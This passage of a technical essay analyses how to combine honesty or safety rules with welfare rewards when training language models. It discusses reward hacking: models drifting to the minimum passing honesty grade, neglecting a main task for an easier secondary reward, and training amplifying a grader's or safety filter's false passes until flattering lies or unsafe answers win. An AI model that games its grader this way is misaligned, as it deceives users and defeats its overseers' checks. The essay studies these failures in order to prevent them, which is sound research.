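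The new method rewards an answer with r = h × s. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a serious violation and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Indirect helpfulness includes support for the user's "underlying well-being and goals", which brings h closer to W than most helpfulness scores. But a model assigns h by reading the answer, and nobody measures what happens to the user.

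The researchers tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, only the approach to safety training was meant to differ. The other pair was o3 and the released GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways. Human reviewers compared the answers within each pair on 2,000 prompts related to wrongdoing, without knowing which model had written which:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Comparisons judged more helpful |
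|---|---|---|
| Controlled, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe.

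The graded safety score may have helped most by making unsafe answers less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The released models differ too much to attribute this gap to the reward alone, but the controlled pair shifted in the same direction.

These results show that a product can work in a major chatbot without an obvious loss of safety, but not that it works better than a gate or a weighted sum, because the comparison was with training to refuse. The new method also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning began, which may account for some of the benefit. A small drop in s may be tolerable for a vague hint about fireworks, but a developer may not want to be as lenient with small deceptions.

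### A product against a weighted sum

A more direct comparison comes from RedNote, a Chinese content platform. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a model to write answers to users' searches. They divided its scores into basic requirements, such as not inventing facts, and user-facing aims, such as putting the main answer first. Their reward was

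$$r = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m} \times U$$

where each s is one of the m basic scores, U is a weighted average of the user-facing scores, and δ is a small number, 0.01, that keeps the calculation stable when a score is zero. The researchers also trained a model on a weighted sum of the same scores. Their reward system then graded the results:

| Training | Not inventing facts | Basic quality | Format | Usability |
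|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.918 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.794 |
| Weighted sum | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.860 |
| Product | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.910 |

The product did better than the weighted sum in three of these columns and slightly worse on basic quality. Wu and colleagues say that the weighted sum sometimes sacrificed basic requirements for small gains elsewhere during training. By the end of training, though, the weighted sum had raised all three basic scores above the starting model's. Whether either method caused erosion is unknown, because finding out would require a comparison with a model trained on the basic requirements alone.

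The same reward system trained and graded the models, which may have inflated their scores. But human experts who compared answers to 1,000 searches preferred the product-trained model to the alternatives they saw. In a live test against the starting model, it increased the rate at which users engaged meaningfully with answers by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%. The test measured what users did on the platform, not how they fared afterwards.

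The formula penalizes a zero on one basic score less than it appears to. If one of three basic scores is zero and the others are perfect, the answer keeps 21% of its user-facing score. If one of nine is zero, it keeps 60%, because each score counts for less in the average. Adding rules to such a reward therefore weakens each existing rule unless the developer also changes the formula.

For the novelist, however, this formula ranks a better answer first than the simple product does. On the three criteria in her rubric, the blunt truth scores 0.36, the truth with a plan 0.48, the half-truth 0.17 and the lie 0.04. The half-truth falls so far because its zero for omission now counts as a near-total failure on one rule, whereas it was a moderate loss in the weighted average.

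### Strict priority in practice

Strict priority is straightforward when each rule is either satisfied or not. A developer can count the rules that each answer satisfies and give each rule more weight than all the lesser criteria combined.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) shows that a formula meant to give strict priority can fail to do so. The researchers trained a model to write research proposals, which a judge checked against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five were primary, including feasibility and a sound method, and four were secondary, including length. The paper calls the reward "lexicographic", meaning strict priority. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, primary and secondary. The last column below shows a formula that does give strict priority, with five points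 for each primary criterion met and one for each secondary criterion met.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Published reward | Five points per primary criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Under the published formula, a proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns a reward of 7, more than a proposal that meets all five primary criteria. If the first proposal improved to meet a fourth primary criterion, its reward would drop from 7 to 4.

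Even so, the trained model scored higher than the starting model on all five primary criteria, though several differences were within the margin of error. One likely reason is that its first drafts met only about 1.5 primary criteria on average. At that level, the reward is the total number of criteria met, so meeting another primary criterion raises it. After feedback, the average rose to about 3.2, close to the point where the reward drops. An adviser that already follows most of its rules would be near that point from the start.

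### Why ties almost never happen

Rule grades on a fine scale create a different problem, because strict priority uses welfare only when two answers have exactly the same rule grade, and such ties are rare. Suppose four answers have grades spread uniformly at random between 0.80 and 1.00. If the grader rounds to the nearest hundredth, two or more answers will share the top grade about 9% of the time. This falls to about 1% with rounding to the nearest thousandth, and to practically zero with unrounded probabilities from a language model. W then has no influence, and a meaningless difference of 0.0001 in R can determine which answer the model learns to give.

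Treating small differences in rule grades as ties can leave no best answer. Suppose that differences of less than 0.10 count as ties, and that three answers have rule grades of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.81 and welfare scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. The answer at 0.88 ties with the one at 0.95 on rules and beats it on welfare. The answer at 0.81 beats the one at 0.88 in the same way. But the answer at 0.95 beats the one at 0.81, because their rule grades differ by 0.14, so each answer loses to another. Fixed bands, such as treating every grade from 0.80 to 1.00 as equal, avoid this circle, but they are equivalent to gates.

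Researchers who want strict priority in language models generally approximate it. *SPA* (2025) calls it infeasible to optimize harmlessness fully before starting on helpfulness, and instead trains on pairs of answers chosen to reflect that order. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also lets developers make safety the main objective and helpfulness a secondary one, and urges them to check that the order suits the intended use.

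*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) combines priorities with gates. The method starts with several specialist models, each trained for one objective. When the model in training writes an answer, the method finds the highest-priority objective on which the answer falls short and uses the matching specialist to correct the answer. It also removes any part of the correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist. This preserved the most important abilities better than the other methods tested.

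For an adviser, an honesty specialist would correct misleading answers, and a welfare specialist would improve the honest ones without undoing the honesty specialist's work. In principle, this could keep honesty from slipping towards the minimum that a plain gate accepts. However, the published tests involved aims such as correct answers and concise reasoning, and honesty in personal advice is harder to judge.

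### Absolute rules under uncertainty

So far, R has mostly stood for how well an answer complies. A grader can also use R for the probability that the answer complies, but strict priority then raises an old problem in moral philosophy. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) gives a well-known version. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. On an absolutist view, intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong, whatever the benefits. But nobody knows whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose.

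An absolutist could say that the prohibition applies however small the chance that he is innocent. It would then be wrong to shoot him even if he were almost certainly a murderer. This view would forbid nearly everything, because many ordinary acts carry some tiny risk of breaking an absolute rule. Alternatively, the prohibition could apply only when his innocence is certain, but then it would hardly ever apply, since almost nothing is certain.

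An adviser under strict priority is in a similar position. Anything it says about the novelist's prospects has some chance of misleading her, whereas an open refusal to comment has almost none. If R measures only the chance of not misleading her, the refusal might score 0.999 and telling her the truth with a plan 0.98. Strict priority then selects the refusal, even if refusing leaves her much worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a related difficulty for consequentialists, which is that tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses can dominate their decisions.

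The usual reply is to set a limit on risk. The rule forbids an act if the chance of a violation is above the limit, and acts below it are judged by their consequences. In training, this is a gate on the probability of compliance. It lets the adviser discuss the novelist's prospects, but the developer has to be clear about whether the pass mark is a probability or a degree of compliance. A mark of 0.8 may be reasonable for a degree of compliance, but as a probability it would accept answers with up to a 20% chance of being lies.

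A limit also separates answers whose risks are almost the same. With a limit of 5%, an answer with a 4.9% chance of misleading the novelist is judged on welfare alone, while one with a 5.1% chance is rejected. The developer could raise the limit when the benefits are larger, but then a big enough benefit would again justify more risk of deception, which is the trade-off an absolute rule was supposed to prevent.

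A more serious objection, from Jackson and Smith, is that acts can be permissible individually but not in combination. Suppose the adviser wants to make two claims, each with an independent 4% chance of misleading the novelist. Each is within the 5% limit, but the chance that at least one misleads her is 7.8%, so the adviser may make either claim but not both. A system that checks one answer at a time would allow both if they came in separate messages. Over 30 such answers, the chance that at least one misleads her is about 71%.

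The limit therefore needs a unit, such as a claim, an answer or a whole conversation, and philosophers still disagree about whether an absolutist can choose one without being arbitrary. For an adviser, there is a reasonable case for counting by user, since the duty not to deceive is owed to each person separately. Keeping the total risk of deceiving a user below 5% over 30 answers would mean keeping the risk per answer below about 0.17%, if the risks are independent. Few honesty graders are accurate enough to check that, and a developer who tried to enforce it would have to reject a lot of good advice.

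## How the two scores interact during training

A reward formula determines which answer should score highest, but training doesn't use the rewards directly. It compares the rewards for the answers the model has just written to the same message, then rescales the differences. A formula that looks safe can therefore have unexpected effects during training.

### From rewards to advantages

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the formula for the group-relative advantage, which comes from a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

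$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to their size. With a gate at 0.8, the novelist's four answers have an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.26:

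| Answer | R | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| B, truth with a plan | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| C, half-truth | 0.70 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| D, comforting lie | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

Training discourages the half-truth and the lie equally, although their rule grades are far apart. Partial credit for failing answers would give the half-truth an advantage of −0.49 and the lie an advantage of −1.39.

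The blunt truth has a positive advantage only because the two dishonest answers lower the average. If the model had written just A and B, their advantages would have been −1 and 1, and training would have discouraged the blunt truth slightly more than it discourages the lie in the table.

### When every answer passes

As the model learns the rule, fewer groups contain a failure. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of failing, 92% of eight-answer groups contain no failures. The gate has the same effect on every answer in such a group, so only the welfare score can distinguish them.

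Suppose four passing answers have welfare scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60. Their standard deviation is about 0.007, and dividing each score's difference from the average by it gives advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.60, 0.95, 0.25 and 0.60 would give the same advantages. A difference of 0.01 from the average welfare score therefore changes the model as much as a difference of 0.35. It also changes the model slightly more than the difference between the truth with a plan and the group's average does in the first table.

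Training on a pass-or-fail rule alone doesn't have this problem. When every answer in a group passes, the rewards are all equal, so the group provides no useful advantage (*Save Your Saturated Data*, 2026). With W added, the same group produces updates that depend entirely on welfare.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can distort priorities. Its example uses groups of eight answers to maths problems, with a main reward for correctness and a second reward that counts only for correct answers. If all eight are correct and one scores 0.01 lower on the second reward, that answer receives −2.47. If four are correct with full second scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer receives only −1.87. The paper uses a slightly different formula for the spread. Late in one of its training runs, every answer was correct in 16% of the maths groups used for updates.

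Small differences in W are also the most likely to be noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this problem in language models that recommend items, where the reward depends on a limited number of people's responses. When the differences between rewards are about as small as the estimation error, the advantages remain large, but their direction depends on which people happened to respond. An adviser's welfare score could easily have this problem, since two sensible answers may differ very little in their effects.

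One remedy is to subtract the average but skip the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. Liu and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained a model to use software tools this way. The model learned to choose the right tools about as well but failed to learn the required format. Skipping the division would reduce the effect of small differences in W, but W would still be the only score separating the answers in an all-pass group.

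A developer could instead divide by the spread across the whole batch of messages. If that spread were 0.25, the difference of 0.01 would produce an advantage of only 0.04. But scaling over the batch can change how much rare failures count. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that when there is a single reward and it varies in only one group out of 25, a final rescaling over the batch makes that group's advantages five times larger. This would help if R were the only reward, because the few groups with a violation would count for more. Most of that boost disappears once W is added and varies in nearly every group.

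Another option is to add a known failure to the comparison. *Save Your Saturated Data* analyses this for groups in which every answer is correct, using artificial answers with a reward of zero. If the developer added a stored lie to the four passing answers above, the passing answers would have advantages between 0.46 and 0.54, and the lie would have an advantage of −2.00. The welfare differences would then matter much less than the difference between passing and failing. According to the paper, however, larger advantages don't necessarily improve performance, so adding more and more failures is not a solution.

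Without such a remedy, the model may drift, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many answers. Making one gentle answer more likely can also make even gentler ones more likely, including some that mislead. When one of these fails the gate, training strongly discourages it. In a group of eight answers where seven pass and earn 0.60 each, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65. The rule then influences training again until failures become rare, after which the drift can resume.

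### Drift towards the pass mark

If answers with lower rule grades tend to have higher welfare scores, rule grades drift towards the pass mark, because a gate gives no reward for scoring above that mark.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for systems that must keep a cost below a limit. If changes that raise the reward also raise the cost, a system below its limit can gain reward by using some of its remaining allowance. The paper presents this as an opportunity, which makes sense when the cost is something like energy use. For an adviser, using the allowance means being less honest while staying within the limit.

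A rough calculation shows how much honesty might be lost under a gate. Suppose the rule grades (R) of the adviser's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose also that the welfare score (W) is 0.60 when R is 0.90 and rises by 1.5 points for each point R falls, and that training can shift the mean of R but not its spread.

At first, only about 0.04% of answers fall below the pass mark of 0.8. But the average reward under the gate is highest when the average rule grade is about 0.86, where about 2.5% of answers fail. Lowering the average further would lose more reward through failed answers than it would gain through welfare. At 0.86, about 18% of eight-answer groups contain a failure, compared with 0.3% at the start. The rule therefore becomes relevant again only after the failure rate has risen roughly sixtyfold.

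These figures are invented and assume a grader that makes no mistakes, so they don't predict what a real adviser would do. They do show that a model can reach the optimum under a perfectly accurate gate and still break the rule more often than it did before. The partial-credit formula, which gives passing answers 1 + W, would reduce the failure rate at the optimum only to about 1.9%. The developer could also reward compliance above the pass mark, but in this example the drift stops only if each point of R earns at least 1.5 points of reward. Doing this brings back the exchange rate that the gate was supposed to remove.

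### Weights and actual influence

Weighted sums have a different problem, because a score that hardly varies has little influence whatever its weight. Suppose a developer gives R a weight of 0.7 and W a weight of 0.3, and the standard deviation within a typical group is 0.05 for R and 0.4 for W. R contributes a spread of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to the total, while W contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The exchange rate is still 2.33, but welfare decides most comparisons because the answers differ much more on it.

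Bai and colleagues derive this effect for rewards that developers simply add together, where each reward's influence is proportional to its standard deviation. To give R seven-thirds as much influence as W in this example, the developer would have to give R about 95% of the weight. The spread of R also usually shrinks as more answers follow the rule, so R loses influence as training succeeds.

Liu and colleagues propose standardizing each score within its group before adding the scores together. Their method, GDPO, keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. For example, GRPO gives two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2, even though the better answer satisfied one aim in the first pair and two in the second. GDPO gives the second pair larger advantages. It consistently outperformed GRPO in tests on tool use, maths and coding.

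For an adviser, though, standardizing makes the exchange rate depend on which answers the model happens to write. The table shows the sum of the standardized scores, with equal weights, for the novelist's original four answers and for a group where a second copy of the truth with a plan replaces the lie:

| Answer | Group with the lie | Group without the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | −0.50 | −0.50 |
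| B, truth with a plan | 0.29 | **0.39** |
| C, half-truth | **0.59** | −0.28 |
| Fourth answer | −0.38 (the lie) | **0.39** (second copy of B) |

The half-truth wins in the first group, which includes the lie, and loses in the second, which doesn't. The lie's very low rule grade widens the spread of R, so each point of R counts for less after standardizing. The exchange rate is 0.70 with the lie and 1.47 without it. Adding a worse answer to a group can therefore make training more favourable to a mildly dishonest answer in the same group.

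Weighting the rewards also may not prevent a model from pursuing whichever is easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give an example with two ways of answering. The first always earns the secondary reward and earns the main reward 10% of the time. The second earns the main reward 91% of the time and the secondary reward 10% of the time. When the two rewards are added with equal weight, the first averages 1.10 points and the second 1.01, so the total favours neglecting the main task.

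They prove that, in this simplified setting and under any rule that treats the two rewards alike, training moves entirely to the first way from any starting point. This could happen to an adviser if comforting answers almost always raised predicted welfare while honest answers sometimes failed the rule check. The result doesn't apply if the score for honesty is easier to earn, as it may be when W comes from real, unpredictable outcomes.

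Li and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on maths and programming. A secondary reward for short answers led some to guess without working out the problem. Lowering its weight delayed this but didn't prevent it. Counting the secondary reward only when the answer was correct worked much better. With four attempts at each problem, one model solved 58.1% with this method and 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added together.

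Giving the main aim a very large weight can prevent its score from collapsing without fully protecting it. Jang and colleagues trained a maths model with GDPO on correctness, quality of reasoning and brevity. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%, and the average answer shrank from about 16,300 tokens (pieces of text) to 6,200. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other aims kept accuracy at 70.0%. A model trained with more emphasis on reasoning reached 74.4%, so training with the large weight on correctness still appears to have missed some possible improvement.

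### Unequal criteria within the rule grade

Nominal weights can be misleading within R too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it and answers that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

In the novelist's rubric, the omission criterion has a weight of 0.3. Suppose the judge often misses omissions and gives incomplete answers an average of 0.8 on this criterion, compared with 1 for complete ones. Because the difference is only 0.2, the half-truth loses 0.06 for its omission, instead of the 0.30 it would lose if the judge scored it 0. Its rule grade rises from 0.70 to 0.94, and it passes the gate.

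Correcting for unequal gains by rescaling the scores can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Rescaling also magnifies the judge's errors on criteria with small gains, and would make them five times larger on the omission criterion.

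Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each group, the method finds a typical low and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.22%. The researchers then trained a small model on writing tasks, using a different judge. Training on the adjusted scores raised the model's result on a writing test from 43.32 to 52.24, while training on the unadjusted scores raised it to 45.83.

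The limits come from the answers in each group, so the adjusted scores show which answers are better but not whether any is acceptable. A developer who uses a gate should therefore apply the pass mark to the original rule grades. The judge still has to notice the omission, because limiting extreme scores cannot recover a difference the judge missed.

### Removing overlap between rewards

Several methods from 2026 try to control how rewards interact after scoring. None of their experiments used measured welfare, so the results are evidence only about competing rewards in general.

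Bai and colleagues propose a method for combining rewards that differ in scale and overlap in what they measure. It first spaces out the answers' scores on each reward so that outliers have less effect. It then uses the correlations between rewards to reduce double counting. For instance, adding two rewards that both favour long answers would count length twice.

The tests covered instruction following, writing, maths and coding. A smaller model trained with the method scored 83.55 on one instruction-following test, compared with 78.56 under GDPO and 76.52 under GRPO. But its score on a creative writing test fell from 30.1 before training to 21.5. The much larger LongCat-Flash model improved on the creative writing test from 70.6 to 89.0, compared with 82.5 under GRPO. Its coding results were mixed.

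The correction for overlap would do little to protect honesty in an adviser with only two rewards. If R and W are on the same scale and have equal weights, the correction multiplies their sum by a constant. This can change how much advice counts relative to other training tasks, but it doesn't change whether the half-truth or the truth with a plan scores higher. The protection has to come from the gates that Bai and colleagues also use.

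### Applying priority to every pair

Leng and colleagues found that a gate alone can leave the main aim worse off. They trained models on maths, coding, instruction following and writing. Each task had a main reward that gated a reward for brevity, and writing also had a gated reward for general quality. They compared GDPO on all the rewards with GDPO that gave the gated rewards no weight, and with two versions of their own method, CONCUR. For a model with four billion parameters, the average test scores were:

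| Training | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO with all rewards | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| GDPO without the gated rewards | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| CONCUR, standard | 48.8 | 68.6 |
| CONCUR, adaptive | 49.5 | 66.8 |

Comparing the first two rows is the kind of test needed to detect erosion, except that it measures correct answers rather than honest ones. Adding the gated rewards lowered the maths score by 7.9 points, even though a wrong answer earned no reward for brevity. The score fell by more than seven points on all three models tested. So although Li and colleagues found a gate much safer than a plain sum, it can still make the main result worse than leaving out the second reward. A developer might keep that reward anyway because of the writing scores.

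CONCUR changes the standardized secondary scores in each group as little as possible while ensuring that an answer with a higher main score never gets a lower secondary score than an answer with a lower main score. The standard version also gives equal secondary scores to all answers with the maximum main score, so brevity has no effect in a maths group where every answer is correct.

The adaptive version relaxes this second requirement if the secondary reward agrees with the main reward's ranking of passing answers more often than it reverses that ranking. A pass-or-fail main reward can't provide this evidence because it gives all passing answers the same score, so on maths both versions ignore brevity among correct answers.

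Both versions of CONCUR scored more than four points higher than GDPO on the overall average for every model. However, much of the writing evidence came from the same judge that supplied the training reward, and the gains were smaller under a second judge. On one model, leaving out the gated rewards gave better maths and coding results than either version.

CONCUR would protect R well, but perhaps by making W almost useless. In the novelist example, the gate first lowers the welfare score of the half-truth from 0.80 to 0.70 and that of the lie from 0.95 to 0.20, so that neither exceeds its rule grade. Among the other three answers, welfare still rises as compliance falls, so CONCUR gives them all the same adjusted score, equivalent to 0.57. R then determines the ranking, which places the blunt truth above the truth with a plan.

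A pass-or-fail rule grade doesn't solve this. The two honest answers would both get the maximum grade, and CONCUR would ignore the welfare difference that W was supposed to capture. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering rule is wrong when a developer would accept a small loss on the main score for a gain elsewhere. An adviser's developer might well accept the loss of 0.05 in R that comes with a useful plan.

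### Correcting answers with specialists

The method of Jang and colleagues, which uses specialist models in order of priority, avoids some of the problems of group comparisons. For a pass-or-fail aim, it checks each answer against a fixed standard, so even if every answer in a group is wrong, it sends each one to the correctness specialist. An answer that meets every standard causes essentially no change to the model.

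A continuous welfare score would still involve a comparison, because the method sends answers with below-average scores to the relevant specialist. The method then protects higher priorities by removing the part of a specialist's correction that opposes them. Suppose honesty has priority over welfare, and the honesty specialist would raise the score of the word "unlikely" by 1. The welfare specialist would lower it by 0.5 and raise the score of "plan" by 0.8. The method removes the −0.5 and keeps the 0.8, so the model can become more helpful without becoming less frank.

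The researchers tested this on competition maths, using a model with about 30 billion parameters. With four specialists, the full method kept 90.6% of the best specialist's accuracy gain, compared with at most 57.1% for the other ways of combining the aims. Without the step that removes opposing corrections, it kept 54.0%. These estimates are uncertain, because the full method's result has a standard error of 15 percentage points and the four-specialist result comes from a single training run.

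Lower priorities benefited less. The full method kept 28.0% of the gain in brevity, while the scores for checking the reasoning and for efficiency fell slightly below the starting model's. If honesty often needed correction, a welfare specialist might similarly have little chance to improve the advice. The developer would also have to train a good welfare specialist first. A specialist trained on ratings from flattered users would teach flattery wherever the honesty specialist did not counteract it.

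## When optimization finds the rule grader's mistakes

Under a gate, an answer that fails the rule check earns nothing for welfare, but the grader makes mistakes, so an answer that breaks the rule can still pass. If the grader misses the omission in the half-truth, for example, the half-truth passes, and its welfare score of 0.80 beats the 0.60 for the truth with a plan.

Training raises W across everything the grader accepts, including false passes. If the false passes score well on welfare, training will favour them over honest answers. A low error rate at the start may not prevent this.

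### What a 2% error rate can let through

The odds formula for a weighted sum needs a small change. Suppose the gate rules out every answer that the grader rejects, and the grader accepts all compliant answers and a fraction f of violations. An accepted violation pays no penalty, so the rule weight drops out:

$$\text{odds of an accepted violation} = \text{reference odds} \times f \times \exp\!\left(\frac{w_W\,\Delta W}{\beta}\right)$$

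Here ΔW is again the welfare advantage of breaking the rule. Let the reference model break the rule in 1% of its answers, which gives odds of 1 to 99. With f at 2%, w_W at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the results are:

| Welfare advantage of the violation (ΔW) | Odds after training | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 82% |

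When breaking the rule has no advantage, the gate cuts violations from 1% to 0.02%. With an advantage of 1, violations are about three times as common as in the reference model, and with an advantage of 2, four in five answers are violations. A weighted sum has the same problem, since it doesn't penalize violations that the grader misses either.

Even large cuts in the grader's false-pass rate offset only small increases in the welfare advantage, ΔW. In this example, once ΔW exceeds 0.78, violations the grader accepts become more common than all violations were in the reference model. Halving the false-pass rate to 1% raises that threshold only to 0.92. To offset a one-point increase in ΔW, the developer would have to cut the false-pass rate by a factor of 148.

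Limiting W to between 0 and 1 would keep ΔW from exceeding 1, which at these settings would keep the odds at or below 0.03. But if the developer also halved β to 0.05, a ΔW of 1 would give odds of 4.4.

### Why the error rate changes

The 2% is the grader's error rate on the reference model's answers. Developers can estimate such a rate from expert labels before training, but it will change during training. Training removes the violations that the grader catches and keeps the ones it misses, so the grader misses a growing share of those that remain.

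Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this in actual training. They trained language models on arithmetic, where software can check the true answer, and deliberately built mistakes into the grader. Random mistakes mostly slowed training, and the models still reached about the same accuracy in the end. In other runs, the grader consistently accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy levelled off below what a correct grader would have produced.

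The researchers then halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse. An honesty grader could have a similarly one-sided fault if it caught omissions that discourage the user but missed those that flatter her. Arithmetic is very different from personal advice, but the experiment shows that a grader's error rate at the start of training can be a poor guide to how well the trained model performs.

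Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A model can learn to produce the kinds of answers that a grader reliably gets wrong, though it can't learn to produce random errors. Graders may also miss a larger share of wrong answers as models improve. One grader in the survey caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on a fixed set of answers understate how many false passes will occur during training, though they note that no study has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

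Some false passes do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined existing faults in a set of programming tests. The wrong programs that passed looked like honest attempts, and the tests had no built-in loophole for a model to exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the faults inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20.

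### Contamination and amplification

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies how a filter's mistakes interact with the score used to rank the answers it lets through. In the procedure, a model writes N answers to a message, a filter rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer left. The procedure gates answers by selection, without any training.

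The problem can be divided into two stages. Contamination occurs when violations enter the set of accepted answers. Amplification occurs when the reward model ranks a violation highly, which further increases the chance of choosing it. With contamination alone, a random choice among accepted answers would return violations at a constant rate, however many answers the model wrote.

Their simplest example is a simulation with three kinds of answer:

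| Kind of answer | Share of samples | True quality | Spread of errors in the reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe and rejected | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reward score is the true quality plus a random error. "Spread" means standard deviation. The procedure returned a violation 2.3% of the time with one sample, excluding cases where the filter rejected everything, and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 samples. The average true quality of the chosen answer fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

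The highest-scoring accepted answer is typically unsafe, even though unsafe answers are rare and score worse on average. Among 8,192 samples, about 3,200 are safe and accepted, and the highest score among them is typically about 1.5. Only about 82 are unsafe and accepted, but their scores vary so widely that the highest is typically about 2.6.

Two variations confirm the explanation. When the researchers gave both accepted groups the same spread of errors, violations disappeared by 32 samples. When they removed the false passes, there were no violations at any sample size. So taking more samples is harmful only if the filter lets violations through and those violations disproportionately get the highest scores.

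Wachi and colleagues state this as a condition on the upper tails of the scores. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The chance of choosing a violation approaches 1 as N grows if there are cutoffs t_N such that

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$$

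Multiplying the probability of a given kind of answer by N gives the expected number of those answers among N samples. The condition means that, far enough up the scale, a large sample contains many violations that the grader accepts and almost no safe answers.

This condition doesn't depend on the filter's average accuracy, so a very accurate filter can still fail. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a violation that the filter accepts, every other answer is safe, and the violations always score slightly higher than the safe answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from about 3,000 samples would then select a violation with 95% probability.

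### Why another reward model reversed the result

The researchers also tested the procedure with real language models. They took 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers, and had a Qwen model write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the ones that passed. The researchers identified violations with another classifier, from a safety test called HarmBench.

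With Beaver, violations rose from 9.1% of chosen answers at one sample to 13.4% at 256. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, violations fell to 6.8%. The answers, the filter's decisions and the violation labels were the same, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

A violation can win in two ways. Either the filter has accepted no safe answer, or the best accepted violation outscores the best safe answer. Separating these cases gives the following figures, which don't add up exactly because of rounding:

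| How the violation won | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Outscored the best safe answer | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| **Total** | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The first row falls because, with more samples, at least one answer is almost always safe. The second row depends on whether the accepted violations or the safe answers have the highest scores. The accepted violations were more likely than the safe answers to score very highly with Beaver, and less likely with Skywork.

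This difference may come from how the reward models were built, though Wachi and colleagues don't make that connection. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, where raters ranked answers for helpfulness separately from harm. Training a reward model on the helpfulness rankings does little to make it score harmful answers lower. A developer who builds W separately from R would separate the two judgments in a similar way, and W might then do little to penalise lies.

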